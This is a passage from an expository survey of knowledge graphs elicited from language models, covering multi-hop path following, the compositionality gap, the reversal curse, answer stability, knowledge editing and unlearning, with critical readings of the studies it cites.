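Paths can also describe a graph as a whole. Ghosh and colleagues used software to identify the language of each triple in the GPT-4.1 graph, and found that 91.5% of the content was in English because the prompts were. Of the paths that started from an English entity and moved to one in another language, only 22.6% returned to an English statement. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, the figure was below 10%.

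Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the model's knowledge in other languages forms its own densely connected clusters. Most of the graph is in English, so if links ignored language, a path that left English would nearly always return to it quickly.

The graph is clearly divided by language, but this may be partly because of how the software built it. The crawl stopped at depth 10, so a path that reached a Japanese name late may have ended there because the software never asked the model about that name. Such a path doesn't return to English, but that isn't evidence of a dense cluster. The software also identified entities by spelling, and merging names such as "München" and "Munich" would create new paths back into English.

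Whatever the cause, the effect on a search is much the same. A path may lead from an English name to a Japanese one but not back, so a search that follows arrows in only one direction can miss the connection if it starts from the wrong name.

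## Whether a model can follow a path whose steps it knows

A path search joins triples that a model wrote in separate answers. Suppose a model writes (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) in an answer about the song and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) in an answer about Lennon. The graph then has a two-hop path from the song to Ono, but the software, not the model, joined the triples.

Testing whether the model can follow the path too requires asking the whole question, "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", so that the model has to supply the bridge entity, Lennon, itself. It also requires asking about each step separately, because a model that doesn't know who performed the song can't follow the path. There are four possible outcomes.

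| Separate steps | Whole question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | The model followed the path, or it linked the song directly to Ono |
| Both right | Wrong | The model has both facts but did not combine them |
| At least one wrong | Right | A guess, a direct link, or a fact that the model states only under some wordings |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | The missing fact is enough to explain the failure |

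### A path score without the whole question

One early score for paths does not test whether a model can follow a path whose steps it knows. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, took facts from T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text. They picked 50 random entities from each of several popular categories, such as politicians and actors, and looked for two-hop paths starting from each entity. They favoured frequent pairs of relations, such as record label followed by founder, and took ten random paths per entity where no pair was frequent. The two relations in a path had to differ.

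They then tested each triple as a fill-in-the-blank sentence in several wordings. If s₁ and s₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a path's score is

path score = (s₁ ∧ s₂) / (s₁ ∨ s₂)

The numerator is 1 if the model gets both triples right, and the denominator is 1 if it gets at least one right. A path therefore scores 1 if the model gets both and 0 if it gets only one. If it gets neither, the formula divides zero by zero, so these paths presumably drop out of the average.

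| Model | Top answer only | Any of top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| RoBERTa | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| T5 | 0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | not tested |

Without the combined question, the score can't measure how well a model composes two triples, although Mruthyunjaya and colleagues present it that way. If a model gets each triple right with probability *p*, independently, its expected score is *p*/(2 − *p*). A model that recalled 90% of single facts would score 82% even if it failed every two-hop question. By the same formula, GPT-4's score of 6.4% corresponds to recalling about 12% of single facts. That seems too low for GPT-4, so the fill-in-the-blank format, which was designed for models like BERT, may partly explain the score.

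Two other tests in the same paper do check whether a model links the two ends of a path directly. One uses chains of subclasses, in which C is a kind of B and B is a kind of A. When GPT-4 got both steps right, it also linked C to A 28.57% of the time. The other uses combinations of relations such as father and spouse, since a father's spouse is usually the mother. GPT-4 scored 20.45% on this test and BERT scored 20%. Some of these results may be based on very few chains, since 28.57% is two in seven and 20% is one in five.

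### The compositionality gap

A better measure takes only the questions whose steps the model gets right and counts how often it still gets the whole question wrong:

gap = (both steps right, whole question wrong) / (both steps right)

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced this compositionality gap in 2022 and measured it on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. As Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) describe in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, larger models improved faster on single-fact questions than on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink with size.

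It shrinks in later models, though not to zero. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) used four tasks with 100 examples each. Models had to name the capital of the country a park is in, give the birth year of a book's author, translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, and add 100 to a number and double the result.

| Model | Reasons in writing first | Gap |
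|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | No | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405B | No | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | No | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | No | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 31% |
| GPT-4o | No | 49% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 18% |

Most of the gain from size comes at the smaller sizes, and the gap did not narrow between the 70B version of Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405B version. Some of the failures may also come from the format, because the models had to work out the task from ten examples, such as a park followed by a capital.

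The gap also depends on what counts as knowing a step. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) credited a model with a fact only if it answered consistently across several wordings of the question. This stricter test excluded 15 to 44% of the cases that a single check would have admitted, and lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Some apparent failures to combine facts are therefore failures to recall one of them reliably.

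Even with the stricter check, three models of 7 to 8 billion weights had failure rates of 0%, 12% and 47% on questions with two facts, although they recalled single facts about equally well. Each rate comes from only 17 to 25 cases. The questions ask which of two events came first, so the model has to compare two dates, which is easier to do in either order than following a path.

### Answering at once or reasoning first

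Results differ most between immediate answers and answers that follow written reasoning, often called a chain of thought. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested both with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason first. Models did much worse when they had to answer immediately. The table shows two of the best models. "Filler" means that the numbers 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt, which adds no information but gives the model more positions at which to compute.

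| Model | Filler | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when answering immediately, so its near-perfect score with reasoning depends almost entirely on writing the steps down.

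The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of each answer and rejected any reply that included reasoning, but still estimated a chance of just under 10% that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the results. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Greenblatt expected the improvement to continue, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

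Putting the facts in the prompt removes the problem of recalling them, but small models can still fail to combine them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests this with a prompt that gives three people's birth years, states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of the second three was born. Most of the paper's models, which had up to 8 billion weights, stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens (words or word pieces) of unrelated text were added. Opus 4.5, by contrast, answered Greenblatt's two- and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated them.

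### When the two ends are linked directly

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models much smaller than Opus 4, with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, on 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris. They got nearly every individual step right and answered 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly (55–60%), compared with Opus 4's 31% on Greenblatt's. They surely scored higher because their questions were easier, not because they follow paths better. Some questions may not have required a path at all. The Eiffel Tower and Paris appear together in many texts, so a model can link them without going through France.

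Researchers call such a direct link a shortcut. It can produce a right answer to a two-hop question even if the model uses neither of the two triples. There are three main ways to guard against it.

One test is to remove part of the question and see whether the answer stays the same. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) wrote 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and dropped, for each model, those it still answered correctly with part of the question missing. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This left between 70,000 and 74,000 questions per model. The test detects answers that depend on popular names or on a strong link between the song and Ono, but not answers learned from text that states the complete fact, such as a sentence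 about the wife of the man who sang "Imagine".

Another is to chain facts that rarely appear together. For example, few texts connect Tesla's age at death with radon. Greenblatt also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

The strictest control is to train models on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains like this, the training data also contained the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. For another 243 chains, it contained only the individual facts.

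On these 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. They did succeed when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and they could often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

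Invented facts therefore rule out false successes, but they can cause failures that real facts would not, because Hay appears in the model's training text only in paraphrases of a few sentences, while Python appears in thousands of contexts. Tests with real facts can't rule out false successes, because nobody can search a model's whole training text for every possible shortcut.

### The route through the layers

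A more direct approach is to look for the bridge entity inside the model. These models are all transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each word, every layer updates the activations it receives from the layer below, and a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier words. During a single pass, information never moves back down the stack. To answer at once, a model therefore has to identify Lennon in a low enough layer that the layers above can still supply his spouse.

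Yang and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama 2, using about 45,600 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they converted the activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into scores for possible next words and checked whether "Stevie" scored higher than when the phrase named another song, such as "Thriller". In the best layer, the singer's name scored higher with the right song in 71% of cases for the 7B model and 78% for the 70B model, where chance would give 50%.

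For the second hop, they nudged the activations in the direction that raised the score for "Stevie". If the model uses the bridge, its answer should move closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the 7B model and 61% for the 70B model, so the second hop did not improve with size.

The two effects occurred together in 46% of cases for the 7B model. This is above the 25% expected by chance, but one effect occurred in 71% of cases and the other in 64%, so they would coincide in about 45% even if they were unrelated. The evidence is better for particular kinds of question. In the 70B model, both effects were common for 12 of the 52 kinds, such as questions about the anthem of a president's country.

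Biran and colleagues used a method that can read whole names. They copied an activation from the two-hop question into a second prompt, where the model had to describe what it represented. If the model wrote "John Lennon", they concluded that the activation encoded him. They looked for the bridge at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and for the answer at the last word of the question. They compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both steps. The table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable.

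| Model | Layers | Bridge, whole question right | Bridge, whole question wrong | Answer, whole question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge appears before the answer in every model, which fits the idea that models take the two steps in sequence. Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail because they find the bridge too late. The table supports this for Llama 3 and Pythia 12B, but for the other three models the difference is tiny or reversed. The method found the bridge in only 41 to 78% of cases, so the averages leave out many questions.

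### Repairing a failed path

If the second step comes too late, giving the model more layers should help. Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the model continue. At least one such substitution produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, depending on the model and the word.

The layers evidently can complete many of these paths, but "at least one" is a lenient criterion. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and only one has to succeed. Biran and colleagues don't give a way to choose the right pair in advance, so they describe the method as a tool for analysis.

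In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on two-hop questions in fill-in-the-blank form. Answering directly, the models got 43 to 51% correct. Shi then replaced the activation at the end of the first description with the one the model produces when it reads the name of the bridge, the entity that links the two hops, in a neutral sentence, "This is about ...". Accuracy rose to between 57 and 68%. In a related test, the replacement worked in early and middle layers but not in late ones, as expected if the model needs the remaining layers for the second step.

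Many, but not all, of these failures thus come from a poorly formed bridge. Even with a clean copy of the bridge in place, the models missed about a third or more of the questions, although they knew 86 to 91% of the second steps. The small models tested on 20 chains also often seemed to fail at the second step. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for instance, they might stop at the bridge and answer "Denmark".

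Storing the facts in the wrong order of layers cannot be the whole explanation either. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a model stored facts in random layers, about half of all chains would have their first fact below their second, so accuracy should be around 50%, but it was at chance. They also forced the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 on the first facts and only higher layers on the second ones, but the model still could not combine them.

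### Facts that work only as a first step

A small experiment offers a possible reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but two-hop questions made from only some of them. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been part of a two-hop question in training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had only appeared on its own, the model stayed near chance, however long it was trained.

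Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn. When the model trains on a single fact, such as Lennon's spouse, the lower layers get from the word "Lennon" to Ono, and the upper layers only have to turn this into an output word. In a two-hop question, however, Lennon first appears halfway up the stack. By then the computation has passed the layers that hold the fact, and the upper layers have never learned to get from Lennon to Ono.

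Two results from Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. Training the upper layers on single facts in the form of activations, without any two-hop questions, substantially improved performance on the questions the model had failed. A model they built to run the same layers twice, so that the second step can use the facts in the lower layers, succeeded on every type of question.

The account would also explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could combine the fact about Kevin's favourite language with the fact about who created Python. During their original training, the models had probably read about Python's creator in many contexts, including some that didn't name the language directly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 100,000 people. For those who had never appeared in combined facts during training, a model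 recalled 97% of single facts but almost never correctly answered questions like "What is the birthday of X's friend?" But both experiments used artificial training data, and large models learn from far more varied text.

A model sometimes gets the right answer without any visible sign of the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers in the 3B version of Llama 3, using only questions whose steps the model knew. The English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers when the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, but there was no trace of the director when it went from a film to its director's year of birth. Most questions clearly showed one of these two patterns, and the model could be accurate with either.

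They found that direct answers were most common where adding the same shift to each input's word embedding roughly gives the embedding of its answer. A missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one, since the bridge might be present in a form their method can't read, though they got similar results with a second method.

### What a path in an elicited graph stands for

A graph can represent a model's facts correctly even when the model's immediate answer is wrong. The model may well follow the path if it can write down the bridge first. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name is an ordinary part of the input, and the second step can start from the lowest layer. A path search works in a similar way, looking up one triple after another. An elicited graph is therefore a reasonable guide to what a strong model can work out in writing over two or three hops, but a poor guide to its immediate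 answers.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the path. Deleting a director from the graph would break the path from a film to the director's year of birth, but might not change the model's answer.

Graphs also don't show whether a model can use a fact at every step of a path. The arrow from Lennon to Ono looks the same wherever it occurs, but in Zhang and colleagues' model, a fact could work as a first step and fail as a second one.

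There is much less evidence about paths between everyday concepts, because nearly all of these tests involve named people, places and works, with relations that have one answer. The test most like the path from whale to mammal to lungs is the one on chains of subclasses, and its samples may be tiny. Shortcuts are also harder to rule out for concepts. For example, a model could link whales to lungs through the many sentences about whales coming up for air, without using the step through "mammal".

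Testing every path is impractical, since GPTKB 2.0 alone has roughly 160 million two-hop paths, estimated from its average number of links per entity. One could instead test a sample, asking each whole question once for an immediate answer, once with written reasoning and once with the first entity removed. The results would give a rate for each kind of path, which a user could check before assuming that the model itself makes the connection a path shows.

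## Whether related facts agree and change together

A graph that contains (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) should also contain (Yoko Ono, spouse, John Lennon). If a model holds facts as a connected system, its statements should agree in this way, and changing one fact should change the others that depend on it. Researchers can check for agreement by reading the graph, but they have to alter the model to check whether related facts change together.

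### Four constraints

| Constraint | If the graph contains | It should also |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) | contain (Yoko Ono, spouse, John Lennon) |
| Inverse | (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) | contain (Mary Lee Pfeiffer, child, Tom Cruise) |
| Type restriction | (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) | class both Lennon and Ono as people |
| Implication | (Paris, capital of, France) | contain (Paris, located in, France) |

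Inverting a fact usually requires changing the relation as well as swapping the entities. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inversion of "A is B". For example, "a whale is a mammal" implies that mammals include whales, but not that a mammal is a whale.

A graph can break a constraint without containing a contradiction. If the triple from Ono to Lennon is missing, the graph lacks a fact but states nothing false as a result. If the graph lists a city as Lennon's spouse, something in it must be wrong. A graph can also satisfy the constraints and still be false, for example by listing Lennon and Queen Victoria as each other's spouses.

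### Who is to blame for a missing spouse

Ghosh and colleagues audited the 20 most frequent symmetric relations in the GPT-4.1 graph. "Sibling" was the most complete, with a matching reverse triple in 23% of cases, and "spouse" had one in 16%. The model, the crawl or the clean-up software could each be responsible for the missing triples.

The crawl can miss a spouse because it requests facts about each person only once, or not at all if the name first appears in the last round. To see how much this matters, Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the expected name in 9%, gave no name in 13%, and made up an answer in the other 78%. If the sample is representative, asking again for every missing spouse would raise completeness from 16% to only about 24% (16 + 0.09 × 84).

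The crawl's single question therefore doesn't explain most of the gap. The test doesn't support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry". GPT-4.1 may treat marriage as symmetric and still fail to name an obscure person's husband. Some of the original triples were also false. If spouse triples are about as accurate as the graph's other triples about people, roughly a quarter of the 100 questions had no correct answer of the expected kind. A fairer test of symmetry would state in the prompt that A is married to B and ask who B's spouse is.

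The clean-up software caused a different kind of error by merging relations with similar names, including some that point in opposite directions, such as "founder" and "founder of". The graph can then contain both (Microsoft, founder, Bill Gates) and (Bill Gates, founder, Microsoft), which makes founding a company look symmetric. Ghosh and colleagues found 4,841 relations with at least one such pair, but some, including "author" and "abbreviation", are not symmetric.

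Type errors also have mixed causes. More than 4,000 family triples link a fictional character to a real person. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* is married to Eliza Hamilton, whom the graph classes as a real person. The crawl probably caused this error, because its next prompt contained only her name and GPT-4.1 described the better-known, real Eliza.

Ghosh and colleagues think the model is more likely to be failing with the relation "children", whose object is sometimes a person and sometimes a number. Even here the model isn't clearly confused, since people ordinarily fill in "children" on a form with either a list of names or a number such as "3". The relation needs two labels, one for who the children are and one for how many there are.

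### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". This may explain many of the missing spouses.

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them. For one group, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For a second group, the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each group had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. After training GPT-3 on these sentences, they asked it questions in both directions about the first two groups.

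| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict marking, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When tested in reverse, GPT-3 failed completely and did not even give the right name a higher probability than a random one.

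Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may sometimes have declined to discuss private people. But Llama 1 models, which had no safety training to make them decline, showed the same pattern.

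The audit's question about missing spouses has the same form. The graph has an arrow from A to B, and the question starts from B, who will often be the less famous of the two.

### Learning a fact and reading it

The reversal curse nearly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same invented celebrities. The model almost never chose the right name from a short list after they trained it on the sentences, but it almost always did when they put all the sentences in the prompt instead.

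Training adjusts the weights so that each word becomes more likely after the words before it. A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington makes her film more likely after her name, but doesn't make her name more likely after the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training only on forward facts leaves the part of the weights that would store the reverse facts at exactly zero. When the sentence is in the prompt instead, attention can connect the name and the film in either direction.

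Another possible explanation is that models don't understand inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations by training small models from scratch on artificial families. Suppose a model has read "A is the father of B". To answer "Who is the son of A?", it must understand how "father" and "son" are related, but the names stay in the same order. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation the model read but reverses the order of the names.

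With suitable training, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly, but did far worse on the second. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap. The models had learned what the relations mean but still could not answer in the reverse direction. The gap almost vanished for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. The training text used template sentences about made-up people, and accuracy fell when it contained too many names for the models to memorize. But the models had not lost the rules, because with more training text they became better at applying them to new people described in a prompt. This makes it hard to attribute the missing spouses to a model not knowing what marriage is.

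The reversal curse may affect everyday concepts less than celebrities, because a concept such as "whale" appears in far more related facts than a person such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Lampinen and colleagues also built a hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects, copied from the real world but with nonsense names, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Models trained on these facts got some reversals right, though fewer than models given the facts in the prompt. They suggest that other facts can help a model recover the reversed relation. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which connects eagles back to birds.

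### Missing links or lost keys

Adding reversed text to the training data largely removes the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write down what follows from the training sentences, including reversals, and then trained on that text too. Both methods considerably improved models' ability to reverse facts.

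Recent models have a smaller gap even without such measures, though it is not clear why. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. When asked ordinary questions about the encoded facts without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2.

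In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the forward one. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but can't always retrieve it.

Their evidence also fits an explanation that credits the model with less knowledge. Suppose a model has only a one-way link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the club where the band played its first gig. If an open question asks which band played its first gig there, the model can't use the link because the question doesn't mention Oasis. But if Oasis is one of four options, the model can follow the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model list Manchester bands and check each one. Neither result requires a stored link from the club to the band.

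*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the activations of models that overcame the reversal curse by training to fill in words hidden on either side of a fact. BERT-large correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed celebrity questions, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45%. Both scored zero when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a simple classifier generally could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from a step to some other fact. The models appeared to have learned each direction as a separate fact. However, the models were small, each comparison used only about 20 facts, and the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection.

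An arrow in a graph elicited from a language model shows that the model produced the object when given the subject, but not that it can produce the subject when given the object. Path searches that follow arrows in reverse may therefore use connections that the model can't make.

### Why a repeated answer can be fragile

A common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, argue that this is not enough. They asked a model which Brazilian was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and it answered "Marcelo Viana" every time. But when the prompt included other AI agents who agreed on Jacob Palis, another Brazilian mathematician, the model changed its answer.

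If a model gives the same answer to one prompt thirty times, that answer is by far the most likely one after that prompt. The repetition doesn't show how much it would take to change the answer.

Xu and colleagues therefore also ask about surrounding facts, such as other events in Viana's career. Their score for a fact is

S = p* · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

where p* is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for *m* neighbouring questions. The second part is a geometric mean, which punishes a single weak neighbour more than an ordinary average does. If the main answer is always right and three neighbours have 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.43, while an ordinary average of the neighbours would be 0.63. A single neighbour that the model never gets right brings the score to zero.

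The researchers took 2,000 questions from existing tests and added about eight neighbouring questions to each. For each model, they kept the main questions it answered correctly almost every time, then tried to mislead it. In one test, other agents gave a wrong answer or talked about the wrong person. In the other, the misleading information came from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. The table compares about a third of the facts, those with the lowest neighbour scores, with the same number of facts with the highest scores.

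| Model | Agents, low scores | Agents, high scores | Sources, low scores | Sources, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

All groups started at or near 100%, so the neighbour score separates sturdier answers from weaker ones where repetition can't. The difference is moderate, and even the best-supported facts lost 11 to 19 points. The size of the loss also depends on the pressure. In a pilot study with 995 questions, Qwen3 fell from 100% to 33.8%.

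Neighbourhood consistency measures whether the neighbouring answers are correct, not whether they agree with each other. A model whose answers about Viana's life agreed with each other but were false would score badly.

It is also unclear whether neighbouring facts make an answer more stable. A model has usually read more about a famous person, which would improve both the neighbouring answers and the main one without either depending on the other. Xu and colleagues trained a model to keep its answers when the prompt contained related facts or irrelevant text. On 100 newly learned facts, its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative. But this training teaches the model to ignore distractions, not how facts support each other. To find out whether one fact depends on another, researchers have to change one and check whether the other changes.

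### Editing one fact

Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it names Lyon as the capital of France. A coherent model should then change some of its other answers and keep the rest. In 2023, Roi Cohen, who also led the work on LMCRAWL, and colleagues built a test of this, called RippleEdits. It has about 5,000 edits and six kinds of follow-up question. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the six kinds.

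| Kind of question | Example after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Of which country is Lyon the capital? | France |
| Compositionality I | In which region is the capital of France? | Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes |
| Compositionality II | What is the capital of the country where Bordeaux lies? | Lyon |
| Subject aliasing | What is the capital of the French Republic? | Lyon |
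| Preservation | After adding a sibling for someone, who are the others? | The same as before |
| Relation specificity | What is France's currency? | The euro |

The two kinds of compositionality are two-hop paths. In the first, the edited triple comes first and the path continues from Lyon, while in the second it comes last. MQuAKE, another test from 2023, focuses on multi-hop questions whose answers should change after an edit.

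The review *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in the original results, methods that changed the weights handled fewer than half of the related facts correctly, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The reversal curse shows the same contrast between training on a fact and putting it in the prompt.

Some of the successes may come only from repeating words in the edited sentence. *PropMEND* (2025) found that this sentence already contained the answer to 31.9% of the questions about related facts in its test set. A model that has only learned to write "Lyon" whenever France comes up would pass the questions about the French Republic and Bordeaux. It would fail only when the answer is a word that isn't in the edited sentence, such as the name of the region.

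*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested edits in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Such models should be less prone to the reversal curse, so edits might also spread better in them. On the logical consequences of edits, LLaDA scored 33% over nine edits and Dream scored 50% over eight. These samples are far too small to compare the two with other models, but the results give no sign that the problem of edits failing to spread has gone away.

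### Damage that spreads too far

Edits also change facts that should stay the same. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a graph of 432,562 triples that they had checked against Wikidata. They trained four models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, on false replacements such as Lyon for Paris. They then tested each model on facts one to five hops from the edited one that it had answered correctly before the training.

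Across all four models, about 36% of these facts became wrong. A separate comparison tested ways to limit the damage. Without any protection, Qwen3.5-9B lost 93.9% of the facts one hop away and 74.6% of those five hops away.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as errors spreading through connected knowledge. That explanation is doubtful because the damage declines only slightly with distance. In a well-connected graph, five hops can reach a large share of all entities, so facts that far away are barely related to the edit. In another experiment, they made 100 edits at once and tested facts about entirely different entities. Qwen3.5-9B lost about 90% of those too. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 lost 76.5% with one set of edits and only 9.3% with another, taken from MQuAKE. This kind of training seems to damage a model's recall in general, and somewhat more close to the edit.

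Facts were more likely to become wrong when many other triples pointed to the same object. Holding the model's answers steady on a small set of these popular facts reduced the average loss from 79.8% to 68%, while doing so on a random set reduced it only to 74.7%. If a fact's many connections kept it stable, we would expect popular facts to become wrong less often.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes an edit's side effects on the same entity from its side effects on facts that seem unrelated but have similar activations. Facts with similar activations can be far apart in the graph, so the graph doesn't reliably show which facts an edit will affect.

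### Deleting a fact

Unlearning is training that aims to remove something from a model, such as private information. If a model holds its facts as a system, deleting one edge is not enough. A developer who wants a model to forget that whales have lungs could suppress (whale, has, lungs), but the model could still infer it from (whale, is a, mammal) and (mammal, has, lungs). The developer would also have to remove one of these. Removing the second would affect dogs and horses too, so the first is the better choice, although removing it also has side effects.

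*GONE* (2026) is one of two evaluations from that year that use knowledge graphs to test whether related facts change together. It deletes a triple and checks two-hop chains that lead to the same answer, such as from a film to its director and on to the director's country. It also checks whether the model still knows unrelated facts near the deleted one. It uses ConceptNet as well as Wikidata, so it covers everyday relations such as what something is used for.

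*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tests whether the paths that support a deleted triple remain intact in the model. A path's confidence is the lowest confidence of any triple on it. A path counts as broken if, for at least one of its triples, the model answers wrongly, says "Unknown" or has no confidence. To measure damage to nearby facts, the evaluation tests 30 of them within three hops of the deleted triple's subject and object.

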